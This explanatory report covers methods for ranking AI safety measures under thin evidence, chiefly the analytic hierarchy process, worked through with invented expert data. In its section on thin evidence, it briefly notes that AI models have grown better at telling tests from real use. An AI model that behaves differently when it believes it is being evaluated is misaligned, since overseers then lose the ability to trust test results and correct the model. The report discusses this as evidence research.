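# Ranking AI safety measures when evidence is thin and experts disagree

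## Ranking AI safety measures: the problem and its terms

An AI safety measure is a step meant to make harm from AI systems rarer or less severe. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, governments can require outside auditors to inspect those models, and industry bodies can run accident-reporting schemes for companies. Ranking these measures means putting them in order of priority, so that those at the top get money, staff and political attention first. Funders, developers and governments all do this, whether or not they write the order down.

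The formal methods for ranking come from decision analysis, the study of how to choose among options when several things matter at once. Many of them use graded pairwise comparison, in which an analyst asks an expert which of two measures is better and by how much, repeats the question for every pair, and converts the answers into numbers. The best-known version is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty in the 1970s. These methods have long been used in other fields but only recently in AI safety. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judged the standard techniques for choosing among options, including multi-criteria methods, to be largely untested for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

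AI safety measures need ranking because budgets are limited and the lists of proposed measures are long. In May 2026 Singapore convened researchers, developers and officials to agree on a research agenda. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote up the result in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and hope it will inform research funding. For biological and chemical security alone, their priorities include studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, filters that keep weapons-relevant text out of training data, methods for durably removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and screening of commercial DNA orders. The list does not help a funder who can pay for only two of these decide which two to choose.

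Ranking the risks instead of the measures does not solve this. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. Assuming "pragmatic mitigations" were in place, only five risks stayed above 10%. The experts were judging the mitigations as a package, so their estimates don't show which measures would reduce the risks.

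### Why the evidence is thin

Most AI safety measures are hard to rank by effectiveness because there is little evidence of how well they work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with guidance from over 100 experts, found limited evidence that current risk management practices work in the real world, partly because few organisations report incidents or monitor their systems in ways that outsiders can see. Ziosi and colleagues also note that the field is young. AI developers introduced many of their safeguards only recently, and some have no sustained record of use, so developers lack the years of operating experience that show engineers in older industries where a safeguard fails.

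Laboratory tests supply some of the missing evidence, but they can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how a model performs on tests before release and how it behaves afterwards. In one study they cite, language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which weakens the case for any safety measure supported only by good test results.

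The problem is worse for the gravest harms, because they have no base rate, meaning no known frequency. A base rate lets regulators set numerical targets. Ziosi and colleagues recount that the US aviation regulator holds that the probability of failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work to that figure because they can specify in advance how an aircraft might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this condition does not hold for frontier AI, whose systems have general capabilities and operate in open-ended settings. The benefit of a safety measure is the difference between the rate of harm without it and the rate with it, so nobody can observe the benefit if the first rate is unknown. Jackson and colleagues add that analysts of catastrophic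 AI risk dispute both how a disaster would unfold and the numbers to attach to each step. Most work on these risks is also qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios or comparing their importance, which makes it hard to use for prioritising mitigations.

The pace of AI development is another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Their example is the compute threshold, a rule that imposes duties once a model's training has used more than a set amount of computing power. After governments had adopted such rules, developers found that they could raise a model's capabilities by using more computing power when it answers, which a threshold on training does not count. An evaluation of compute thresholds that began before that shift would describe a measure that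 may since have become less effective. The systems that safety measures must cover are also changing. By July 2026, Casper and colleagues were reporting that developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on weak evidence, they may adopt and entrench measures that do nothing or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed in the meantime. Several jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States, have begun to require disclosures and incident reports that should produce evidence faster, but these requirements are too new to know how much they will help.

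Ranking measures by expert judgement is one response to the dilemma. It lets a decision-maker choose an order now, based on the best available opinion, and revise it as results come in. But it creates no new evidence about the measures, and it can hide how little is known, because a priority of 0.42 looks much the same whether it came from a trial or a hunch. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to allocate resources.

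The dilemma also complicates the ranking. One reason the evidence is thin is a shortage of incident reports, so a reporting scheme may prevent some harm directly and also supplies facts for ranking other measures next time. An expert who scores it only on the harm it prevents this year will undervalue it.

### Criteria, scores and weights

Most of the later discussion uses four terms. A *measure* is an AI safety intervention that an analyst ranks against others; other writers call it a control, a mitigation or a safeguard. A *criterion* is a basis for comparing measures, such as risk reduction or cost. A *score* is a number for how well one measure does on one criterion. A *weight* is a number for how much a criterion counts in the overall result.

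Scores describe the measures being ranked, and weights reflect how much the decision-maker cares about each criterion. Two ministries that agree on every score could still rank the measures in opposite orders, without either making a mistake, because one is short of money and gives cost more weight.

### What arithmetic a scale allows

Once scores are numbers, it is tempting to add, average and divide them. Whether the result means anything depends on the scale.

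An *ordinal* scale gives only the order of its levels, so averaging its ratings is not meaningful. Suppose two experts rate one measure 1 and 5 on a five-level scale, and another measure 3 and 3. Both measures average 3. If we relabel the top level 50, the order of the levels is unchanged, but the first measure's average rises to 25.5 while the second's stays at 3.

Saeri and colleagues used a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) with very unequal steps. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" ran up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" began above that. Two risks tie for the highest average score, at 3.49: AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states. But the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. Because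 a single step up the scale can multiply the death toll ten-thousandfold, a tie between averages is poor evidence of a tie in expected deaths. The confidence intervals around the two percentages overlap, so the gap may not be real, but the averages could not have revealed it even if it were.

An *interval* scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so averages and comparisons of differences are meaningful but ratios are not. In Celsius, the usual example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A scale that puts the weakest measure on a list at 0 and the strongest at 100 works the same way, because its zero would move if someone added a weaker measure.

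A *ratio* scale has equal steps and a true zero, so we can say that one value is twice another. A $4 million programme costs twice as much as a $2 million one, whether we measure the cost in dollars or euros.

Risk reduction also has a natural zero, no reduction at all, so in principle it could support ratios. It is much less clear whether experts can judge it precisely enough to give them. The AHP depends on that precision because it treats "A over B by 2" as meaning that A reduces risk twice as much as B.

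### Data and opinion

A *data-based judgement* is a score based on measurements, such as a trial result or a recorded cost. An *opinion-based judgement* is a score based on an expert's assessment because no adequate measurement exists. Analysts obtain opinion-based judgements through expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this method where data are sparse. For instance, an analyst might ask specialists how likely a given safeguard is to fail.

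Many estimates combine data and opinion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts first give experts the known base rates, incident reports and similar past cases. Each expert then states a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The resulting estimate is still opinion-based, however much data informed it, because an equally qualified expert could give a different number. By the same test, a forecast of next year's invoice is opinion-based, but the amount on an existing invoice is not.

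Some opinion-based scores could become data-based if someone funded the right study. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) says the ideal evidence would come from controlled experiments that compare how often attacks succeed with and without AI help. Without such experiments, the research team asked experts to estimate risk from imperfect indicators of an AI model's capability. Experts were also scarce, so the team convened a human panel for only one of its risk models and had language models simulate the panel for the others.

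Scores based on data are not automatically better than scores based on opinion. The warm-sounding models' benchmark scores were good measurements, but they didn't measure what mattered. Saeri and colleagues write that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Honest opinion about the right quantity can be more useful than a precise measurement of the wrong one, provided that nobody later mistakes the opinion for a measurement.

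### Facts and values

When two experts score a safety measure differently, they may disagree about facts. For example, one may think auditors who see only a model's outputs would catch a dangerous flaw, while the other thinks they would miss it. More evidence on this question should bring the two closer together.

Experts may also disagree about values, and evidence can fail to resolve that kind of disagreement. Saeri and colleagues had to place very different harms on the same level of their severity scale, including "authoritarian lock-in" and more than a million deaths. They concede that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths, and no experiment can determine which placement is right. Ziosi and colleagues raise the same difficulty for AI risks in general, which range from financial loss to violations of rights and may seem to have no common unit.

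In practice, experts' scores for safety measures reflect their values as well as their factual beliefs, although ideally values would affect only the weights. "Risk reduction" combines many harms, so an expert who cares most about deaths and one who cares most about democratic institutions can agree on every effect of an audit and still score it differently. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) records significant disagreement about whether current safeguards are appropriate or sufficient. Judging sufficiency also involves both facts and values, because it depends on how much protection the safeguards give and how much risk society should accept.

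Some apparent disagreement belongs under neither heading because the experts understood the question differently, and clearer wording would resolve it. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems on a severity scale that did not cover harm to AI systems, and several experts explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing.

### An invented example

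The methods are easier to follow with numbers, so this report uses one example throughout. Its experts and figures are invented.

A funder wants to rank three measures by cost and risk reduction. Measure A is third-party audits, in which outsiders examine a developer's models and practices. Measure B is interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. Measure C is incident reporting, the systematic recording and sharing of cases in which AI has caused harm. Cost is a data-based criterion taken from the funder's accounts, and lower is better. Risk reduction is an opinion-based criterion, which two experts judge by graded pairwise comparison.

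| Invented input | Basis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction: A compared with B | Opinion | 2 | 1/2 |
| Risk reduction: B compared with C | Opinion | 3 | 1/3 |
| Risk reduction: A compared with C | Opinion | 4 | 1/4 |
| Cost of A | Data | $2M | $2M |
| Cost of B | Data | $4M | $4M |
| Cost of C | Data | $1M | $1M |

In the first row, the 2 means that expert 1 prefers A to B by 2, and the 1/2 means that expert 2 prefers B to A by 2. Every answer from expert 2 is the reciprocal of expert 1's, so the two hold opposite views with equal force. Real experts rarely disagree this exactly, but perfect opposition makes it easy to see how a method handles conflict. The costs are the same in both columns because they do not depend on which expert the funder asks.

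The table contains no weights because the funder has not yet decided how much risk reduction should count relative to cost. It also does not record why the experts disagree. Expert 1 may believe that audits catch more flaws than expert 2 thinks they do, or the two may agree on how many flaws audits catch but disagree about which harms matter most.

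## The analytic hierarchy process: from graded comparisons to priorities

The hypothetical funder has three answers from each expert but no ranking yet. The AHP converts an expert's answers into priorities, which are positive numbers that add to 1, with the highest going to the best measure. Saaty published the mathematics in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (1977) and the full method in a book, *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1980). His *Some Mathematical Concepts of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1991) divides the work into three parts: decomposition, in which an analyst breaks the decision into parts; comparison, in which experts compare those parts in pairs; and synthesis, in which a calculation combines the results across criteria. A ranking on risk reduction alone does not need synthesis, because it has only one criterion.

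### The hierarchy

Decomposition produces a diagram with the goal at the top, the criteria below it and the options at the bottom. One of Saaty's 1977 examples has the welfare of a nation at the top, then a strong economy, health and national defence, then the industries a government might support. The funder's hierarchy is smaller, with spending a safety budget well at the top, risk reduction and cost below it, and the three measures at the bottom.

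The hierarchy lets experts consider one criterion at a time. Saaty, in *How to Make a Decision*, argues that people judge best when they compare two things on a single property. When expert 1 compares audits with interpretability research on risk reduction, the expert should ignore that the research costs twice as much. The funder can compare the criteria in the same way, and the resulting priorities serve as weights.

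An expert who compares every pair of n items makes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which is 3 for three measures, 45 for ten and 276 for 24. Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk (2026) point out in *Stability of Ranking-Dependent Pair-Wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* that the minimum needed is n−1, so most of the comparisons are redundant. The redundant comparisons let the analyst check whether the expert's answers are consistent.

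### The 1 to 9 scale

Experts can give their answers in words, which the analyst converts into numbers.

| Number | Saaty's wording in 1977 | Common later wording | What should lie behind the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal importance | Equal | Both contribute equally |
| 3 | Weak importance | Moderate | Experience and judgement slightly favour one |
| 5 | Essential or strong importance | Strong | Experience and judgement strongly favour one |
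| 7 | Demonstrated importance | Very strong | Practice has demonstrated that one dominates |
| 9 | Absolute importance | Extreme | The evidence for one is as strong as evidence can be |

Experts use 2, 4, 6 and 8 for intermediate answers.

The definitions in the right-hand column are awkward to apply to AI safety. Levels 3 and 5 describe how much better one item is, but 7 and 9 also describe how good the evidence is. Suppose an expert thinks that DNA-order screening prevents nine times as much harm as a disclosure rule, but has only a hunch to go on. The definitions rule out an answer of 9 because the evidence is poor, even though 9 is the only correct answer for the arithmetic that follows.

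Saaty chose nine levels because the psychologist George Miller had argued in 1956 that people can compare only about seven objects at once, plus or minus two. A limit on how many objects people can compare only loosely supports a choice of how many grades an answer should have. Saaty wrote that the best argument for a scale is that it reproduces quantities people already know.

The scale stops at 9 because people are bad at judging very large ratios. Garuti (2018), in *Reflections on Common Misunderstanding When Using AHP and a Response to Criticism*, gives the example of guessing how many baseballs fill a box one metre across, which is far harder than guessing for a smaller box. He therefore limits comparisons to items within a factor of about ten of each other. If the items vary more widely, Saaty sorts them into groups of similar size, with the largest item of one group reappearing as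 the smallest of the next. An analyst can do this with distances or weights, but grouping AI safety measures this way would require much of the knowledge that the ranking is supposed to supply.

### From answers to priorities

The analyst writes expert 1's answers in a grid, where each cell compares the measure in its row with the measure in its column. The diagonal contains only 1s because those cells compare each measure with itself. The cells below the diagonal contain the reciprocals of those above it, so if A scores 2 against B, then B scores 1/2 against A. Mathematicians call this grid a reciprocal matrix.

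| Expert 1 (invented), risk reduction | A | B | C | Product of the row | Cube root | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: audits | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.000 | 0.558 |
| B: interpretability research | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.145 | 0.320 |
| C: incident reporting | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.437 | 0.122 |

The last three columns show the *row geometric mean* method. The analyst multiplies the numbers in each row and takes the cube root of the product, or the nth root for n items. The three roots sum to 3.582, and dividing each by that total gives the priorities. Expert 1 puts audits first, interpretability research second and incident reporting third.

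No set of priorities could reproduce expert 1's answers exactly, because the answers contradict each other. If A reduces risk twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, then A must reduce it six times as much as C, but expert 1 said four. The priorities imply ratios of 1.75 for A to B, 2.62 for B to C and 4.58 for A to C. The method has changed each answer by the same factor of 1.145, lowering the first two and raising the third. *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) gives the general rule that the method finds the contradiction-free matrix closest to the expert's, measuring distance by squared differences between logarithms. On that measure, an answer that is double the fitted ratio is as far off as an answer that is half of it.

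Saaty preferred a different calculation, the *principal eigenvector*. If an expert never contradicts herself, her answer for A against B is exactly A's priority divided by B's. Multiplying each number in row A by the priority of the measure in that column then gives A's priority every time, so the row adds up to three times A's priority. The same is true of the other rows. Real answers contradict each other, so no set of priorities is exactly tripled, but there is always one set for which this calculation multiplies every priority by the same factor. That set is the principal eigenvector, and the factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

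An analyst can find the priorities by repeated multiplication. Expert 1's rows add up to 7, 4.5 and 1.583, or 0.535, 0.344 and 0.121 as shares of their total. Multiplying the matrix by those shares and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 0.559, 0.319 and 0.121. After a few more rounds, the numbers settle at 0.558, 0.320 and 0.122, the same priorities as before. Multiplying the matrix by these priorities scales all three by a common factor of 3.018.

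Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, note that the eigenvector and geometric-mean methods always agree for three items, and expert 1's matrix shows why. Of the two comparisons involving each measure, one has a stated answer 1.145 times the fitted ratio, and the other has a stated answer equal to the fitted ratio divided by 1.145. If each entry in a row is multiplied by the priority of the measure in its column, the row therefore adds up to its own measure's priority multiplied by 1 + 1.145 + 0.874, or 3.018 after rounding. Since this factor is the same in every row, the geometric-mean priorities are also the eigenvector. With four or more items, the errors in different rows need not balance, and the methods can give different priorities.

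### The consistency ratio

The largest eigenvalue also measures how much an expert's answers contradict each other. It equals n, the number of items, when the answers are perfectly consistent, and is larger otherwise. Saaty's *consistency index* is the excess over n, divided by n−1. For expert 1 it is 0.018 divided by 2, or 0.009.

To judge whether an index of 0.009 is large or small, the *consistency ratio* divides it by the average index for random answers. In 1977 Saaty estimated that average for each matrix size by filling 50 matrices with random entries from the scale. His first average for three items was 0.416, which would give expert 1 a ratio of 0.022. Analysts more often use 0.58, from his 1980 book, which gives 0.016. Both ratios are well below the customary limit of 0.10.

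The limit of 0.1 is a rule of thumb. Saaty wrote in 1977 only that one can require a very small ratio, for instance "of the order of 0.1". Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, explain the limit as keeping inconsistency an order of magnitude below the main concern, so that small contradictions remain acceptable. That is a sensible reason for a limit near 0.1, but it does not justify treating 0.09 as safe and 0.11 as unsafe. Garuti applies a stricter limit of 0.05 to matrices of three items.

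Critics have attacked the limit as both too loose and too strict. If Expert 1's answers for A over B and B over C stay at 2 and 3, any whole number from 3 to 9 for A over C passes, even under Garuti's limit, and the priority of audits ranges from 0.53 to 0.64 depending on the number chosen. Waldemar Koczkodaj and Jacek Szybowski made a similar criticism in 2015, which Garuti recounts. Suppose a judge says of three equally long bars that the first equals the second, the second equals the third, and the first is twice as long as the third. The last answer is wrong by 100%, yet the ratio is only about 0.05. Garuti replies that the index describes the whole set of answers, so one should look at the final priorities, which miss the true ones by about 16 percentage points in total. This is a weak defence for someone who wants a ranking, because the priorities come out at 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, which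 puts three identical bars in a strict order.

The limit can also make consistent experts look inconsistent. *Consistency of decision-maker in pairwise-comparisons* points out that a scale ending at 9 makes perfect consistency impossible in quite simple cases. When Saaty compared the wealth of seven nations, he gave the United States 4 over the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union 7 over China. To be consistent, he needed to give the United States 28 over China, but the scale allowed at most 9. His matrix still passed, with a consistency ratio of about 0.08, but an expert comparing safety measures of widely varying strength could fail the test even if their underlying judgements were consistent.

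### Consistent and wrong

Expert 2's matrix, in which every answer is the reciprocal of expert 1's, contains the same contradiction in reverse. Expert 2 thinks that C beats B by 3 and B beats A by 2, which implies that C beats A by 6, but answers 4. The largest eigenvalue and the consistency ratio are still 3.018 and 0.016, but the ranking is now C, B, A, and incident reporting has a priority of 0.625 instead of 0.122. Both experts pass the consistency test comfortably, but if the facts about risk reduction favour either order, at least one expert is badly wrong, and the ratio can't be used to tell which.

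Saaty called consistency necessary but not sufficient for good judgements, and warned that improving it does not bring an answer closer to real life. His own tests supported this. When he compared the 1 to 9 scale with 25 others on problems with known answers, it gave the most accurate results overall, but not always the most consistent ones.

The consistency ratio measures how well the answers fit together, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of their quality. Kampourakis and colleagues wanted to weight ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, simulated networks on which security staff practise. Convening experts would have taken too long, so they asked ChatGPT 5 to simulate a panel of four specialists and make all the comparisons. They also told it to check that the ratio was below 0.10. A language model given that threshold can produce a matrix that meets it, just as a person can. Meeting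 it would be no evidence that four real specialists would agree with the answers.

Analysts can make things worse by asking an expert to revise answers whenever the consistency ratio is above 0.10. Sometimes the expert finds a mistake, which is the purpose of the exercise, but an expert may also change a sincere answer just to lower the ratio. If analysts record the original answers and the reason for each change, readers can tell the two apart.

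### When the two calculations disagree

For four or more measures, an analyst has to choose between the eigenvector and the row geometric mean. They agree whenever the answers are perfectly consistent. Kułakowski, Mazurek and Strada (2020), in *On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method*, derived an estimate of how far apart they can be otherwise, which depends on the inconsistency of the matrix. A low consistency ratio does not guarantee the same ranking, however. Bozóki and Csató give this matrix for five options, with a consistency ratio of about 0.08:

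| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Option 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Option 4 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 5 | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 | 1 |

The eigenvector ranks option 2 first, with 0.390 against 0.366 for option 1, while the row geometric mean ranks option 1 first, with 0.387 against 0.373. Option 1 has its biggest advantage over option 5, which is weak, and option 2 does better against option 3, which is stronger. The geometric mean counts all comparisons equally. The eigenvector multiplies each answer by the priority of the option being compared against, so a large advantage over a strong option counts for more.

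Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, see this as the eigenvector's great strength. If A dominates B and B dominates C, they want the priorities to reflect A's indirect dominance over C as well as the direct comparison between them. They say the geometric mean misses this indirect dominance and can give the wrong order.

But the eigenvector method has two faults that the row geometric mean avoids. First, suppose the analyst asks how much worse each option is instead of how much better. If the expert gives the matching reciprocal answers, the ranking should turn upside down. With the matrix above it doesn't, and reversing the questions makes option 1 the best even though the expert's opinions have not changed. Second, strengthening one answer in an option's favour can lower that option's priority, although Bozóki and Csató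 know of no case where this happens with a consistency ratio below 0.1.

Bozóki and Csató admit that nobody knows how often these problems arise outside constructed examples. They cite a simulation of 2,500 matrices with ratios under 0.1, in which the methods differed only slightly and only options with close priorities changed places. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) reports no universal agreement on the best method, but says that many studies favour the geometric mean in various respects. The geometric mean is also easier to check by hand, which helps when a funder has to defend a ranking to people who lost money because of it. The easiest precaution is to calculate priorities with both methods and, if they disagree about which measure comes first, treat the leading measures as tied.

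### Does "moderately more important" mean three times as much?

So far the calculations have assumed that an expert who says "moderately more important" means three times as much. That claim rests on four premises:

1. The measures really have amounts of the property, and it makes sense to say that one has three times as much as another.
2. The expert can perceive those ratios, and not only the order of the measures or the differences between them.
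3. The expert's words report the ratios, and a given word stands for about the same ratio whoever uses it.
4. For "moderately", that ratio is 3, for "strongly" it is 5, and so on up the scale.

Risk reduction has a natural zero, so experts can treat it as an amount. This is harder to defend when they have to add up deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic institutions before they can compare measures.

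Psychophysicists, who study how sensations relate to physical quantities, have long disputed whether people can perceive ratios. Veit (1991), in *Can people compare stimulus information by a ratio operation?*, describes experiments in which people judged the same stimuli by ratio and by difference. When researchers plotted one set of answers against the other, the points consistently followed a nearly exponential curve. If people were really judging ratios in one task and differences in the other, the two tasks should sometimes rank pairs in opposite orders. For example, going from 10 to 20 is a bigger ratio than going from 100 to 150 but a smaller difference. No single rising curve could then connect the two sets of answers. One explanation is that people make the same kind of comparison whichever question they hear.

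Suppose Expert 1 was counting steps above "equal" instead of judging ratios. An answer of 2 then means one step, 3 means two steps and 4 means three. A is one step above B, B is two steps above C, and A is three steps above C. The answers would be perfectly consistent, and the contradiction that the consistency ratio measured would come from reading differences as ratios.

There is better evidence on whether words mean the same numbers to different people, and it counts against the AHP. In *A Comparison of Verbal and Numerical Judgements in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Huizingh and Vrolijk (1996) write that there is overwhelming evidence that people attach very different numbers to the same words. Two experts who both say "strongly" may mean different things, but the AHP gives them both a 5. Asking experts for numbers avoids this problem if they understand that 5 means five times as much.

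As for the numbers themselves, researchers have proposed several alternatives to 1 to 9. Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997), in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, ran a comparative study because there was too little empirical evidence to choose among them. One alternative, which Ma and Zheng proposed in 1991, runs 9/9, 9/8, 9/7 and so on up to 9/1. "Equal" is still 1 and "extreme" is still 9, but "moderate" falls from 3 to 1.29 and "strong" from 5 to 1.8. Here are expert 1's priorities if the same verbal answers go through each scale:

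| Expert 1 (invented) | 1 to 9 scale | 9/9 to 9/1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| A: audits | 0.558 | 0.392 |
| B: interpretability research | 0.320 | 0.344 |
| C: incident reporting | 0.122 | 0.264 |

The order is the same, and in this example any scale whose numbers rise with the strength of the words would preserve it. A funder who only wants to know which measure expert 1 thinks reduces risk most can ignore the dispute, but the choice of scale matters to one who wants value for money. On the 1 to 9 scale, audits have a priority of 0.279 per million dollars, compared with 0.122 for incident reporting. On Ma and Zheng's scale, with the same words from the expert and the same costs, audits fall to 0.196 and incident reporting leads with 0.264.

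With more items and less consistent answers, the choice of numbers can change the order even on a single criterion. Bozóki and Csató describe a chess tournament of six players in which a win counts as some number p and a loss as 1/p. One player beat one of the two strongest players and lost the other four games. The eigenvector ranks this player last if p is below about 3.5, but ahead of three players who each won two games if p is higher. The row geometric mean gives the same order whatever the value of p. That order is guaranteed to stay the same only when the new numbers are the old ones all raised to the same power, as when p changes from 2 to 4, and switching to Ma and Zheng's scale doesn't do this.

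Critics also point out that, on the 1 to 9 scale, two moderate preferences make an extreme one. If A is moderately better than B (a 3), and B is moderately better than C (another 3), then consistency requires A to be extremely better than C (3 times 3, or 9). Garuti thinks this objection confuses an ordered list of words with a ratio scale, on which 3 times 3 has to be 9. He is right about the arithmetic, but the critics' complaint is about the words, since someone who has twice said "moderately" could easily balk at "extremely". The numbers would then not match what the person meant. Comparion's *The Challenge of Quantifying Judgment*, a help page for AHP software, concedes part of this, calling it "somewhat magical" to get ratios from words that only express an order. It advises users to check whether the resulting priorities reflect their feelings, and to revise their judgements numerically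 or graphically if they do not.

### Saaty's validation exercises

Saaty's main reply to these objections was empirical. He argued that the method's priorities come out close to the actual values for measured quantities, which they should not do if people could not judge ratios or if the scale attached the wrong numbers. In 1977 he reported exercises in which people compared the distances of six cities from Philadelphia, the brightness of objects at various distances from a lamp, the wealth of nations and the weights of objects they lifted by hand. Saaty and colleagues later added the populations of seven Spanish cities and the consumption of seven drinks in the United States, for which an audience of about 30 people agreed on each comparison from general knowledge.

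| What people compared | Item | Priority from judgements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Philadelphia | Tokyo | 0.397 | 0.361 |
| Distance from Philadelphia | Montreal | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| National wealth, 1972 | United States | 0.429 | 0.413 |
| National wealth, 1972 | China | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| US drink consumption | Coffee | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| US drink consumption | Wine | 0.019 | 0.010 |
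| Population of Spanish cities | Madrid | 0.429 | 0.434 |

Critics who say that graded comparisons are meaningless have to explain this evidence. The brightness exercise is especially impressive. Physics predicted shares of 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06, and the second group of observers produced 0.62, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.06. The results for small items are less reliable. The estimate for wine is nearly double the true share, and the estimate for China is about half, although Saaty notes that estimates of China's output varied widely.

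Saaty tested the choice of numbers directly by comparing the 1 to 9 scale with 25 others. He took people's verbal judgements in five applications, converted them with each scale and checked the results against the known answers. The 1 to 9 scale did best overall. But he added that a good judge gets good results on any scale, or by estimating the quantities directly, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from what the judges knew. Some of the later exercises are also weak evidence about verbal judgements. The matrix for the Spanish cities contains an entry of 1.5, which has no verbal equivalent on the scale, so it looks like a direct numerical estimate of a ratio.

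Most importantly, the people in these exercises were comparing things they could see, lift or roughly remember, which nobody can do with the catastrophic risk that an audit removes. Saaty and colleagues accept that validation is much harder when judgements depend on feelings alone and the criteria are all intangible. A funder could ask AI safety experts to compare quantities that someone has already measured, such as the costs of past programmes, and discard the graded answers of anyone whose ratios were far off. This would test whether an expert can use the numbers as ratios, but not whether the expert knows how much risk an audit removes.

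## Other ways to collect and use graded comparisons

In the AHP, an expert compares every pair of items, which becomes impractical as the list grows. A list of 27 safety measures has 351 pairs, and a list of 105 has 5,460. At a minute per answer, the longer list would take 91 hours for a single criterion, and few experts would finish it or answer carefully to the end.

### Leaving out some of the pairs

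In an incomplete design, the analyst asks about only some of the pairs. The comparisons must still connect all the measures, either directly or through other measures. If an expert compares audits only with incident reporting, and DNA-order screening only with data filtering, the analyst can't use the answers to rank audits against screening. When the comparisons do connect all the measures, the *logarithmic least squares* method gives exactly one set of priorities (Csató, 2023, *The logarithmic least squares priorities and ordinal violations in the best-worst method*). This method extends the row geometric mean to grids with gaps by fitting the priorities to the answers the expert did give, which only requires solving a set of linear equations.

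Expert 1 in the invented example answered three questions about risk reduction, but any two of them would connect the three measures. The priorities depend on which question the analyst skips:

| Question skipped (invented example) | A: audits | B: interpretability research | C: incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compared with C | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| B compared with C | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
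| A compared with B | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| None | 0.558 | 0.320 | 0.122 |

Two answers about three measures can't contradict each other, so each of the first three rows fits its answers perfectly. An analyst who saw only one of those rows couldn't tell that another choice of questions could move audits from 0.50 to 0.60. The last row is the rescaled geometric mean of the first three, so asking the extra question in effect averages over the expert's errors. A good incomplete design therefore includes more than the minimum number of questions.

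### The best-worst method

Rezaei (2015) proposed a popular design of this kind in *Best-worst multi-criteria decision-making method*. The expert first names the best and worst items on the list, then compares the best item with each of the others, and each of the others with the worst, on the 1 to 9 scale. This takes 2n−3 comparisons, or 51 for 27 measures and 207 for 105. Rezaei designed the method for weighting criteria, but it works the same way for scoring measures.

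The analyst then looks for priorities that fit the answers. Let w(j) be the priority of measure j, let B and W be the best and worst measures, and let a(B,j) be the expert's answer for B over j. Rezaei (2026), in *Best-Worst Method*, states the problem as choosing the priorities that minimise the largest of these errors across all the measures:

|w(B)/w(j) − a(B,j)| and |w(j)/w(W) − a(j,W)|

The priorities must add to 1, and none can be negative.

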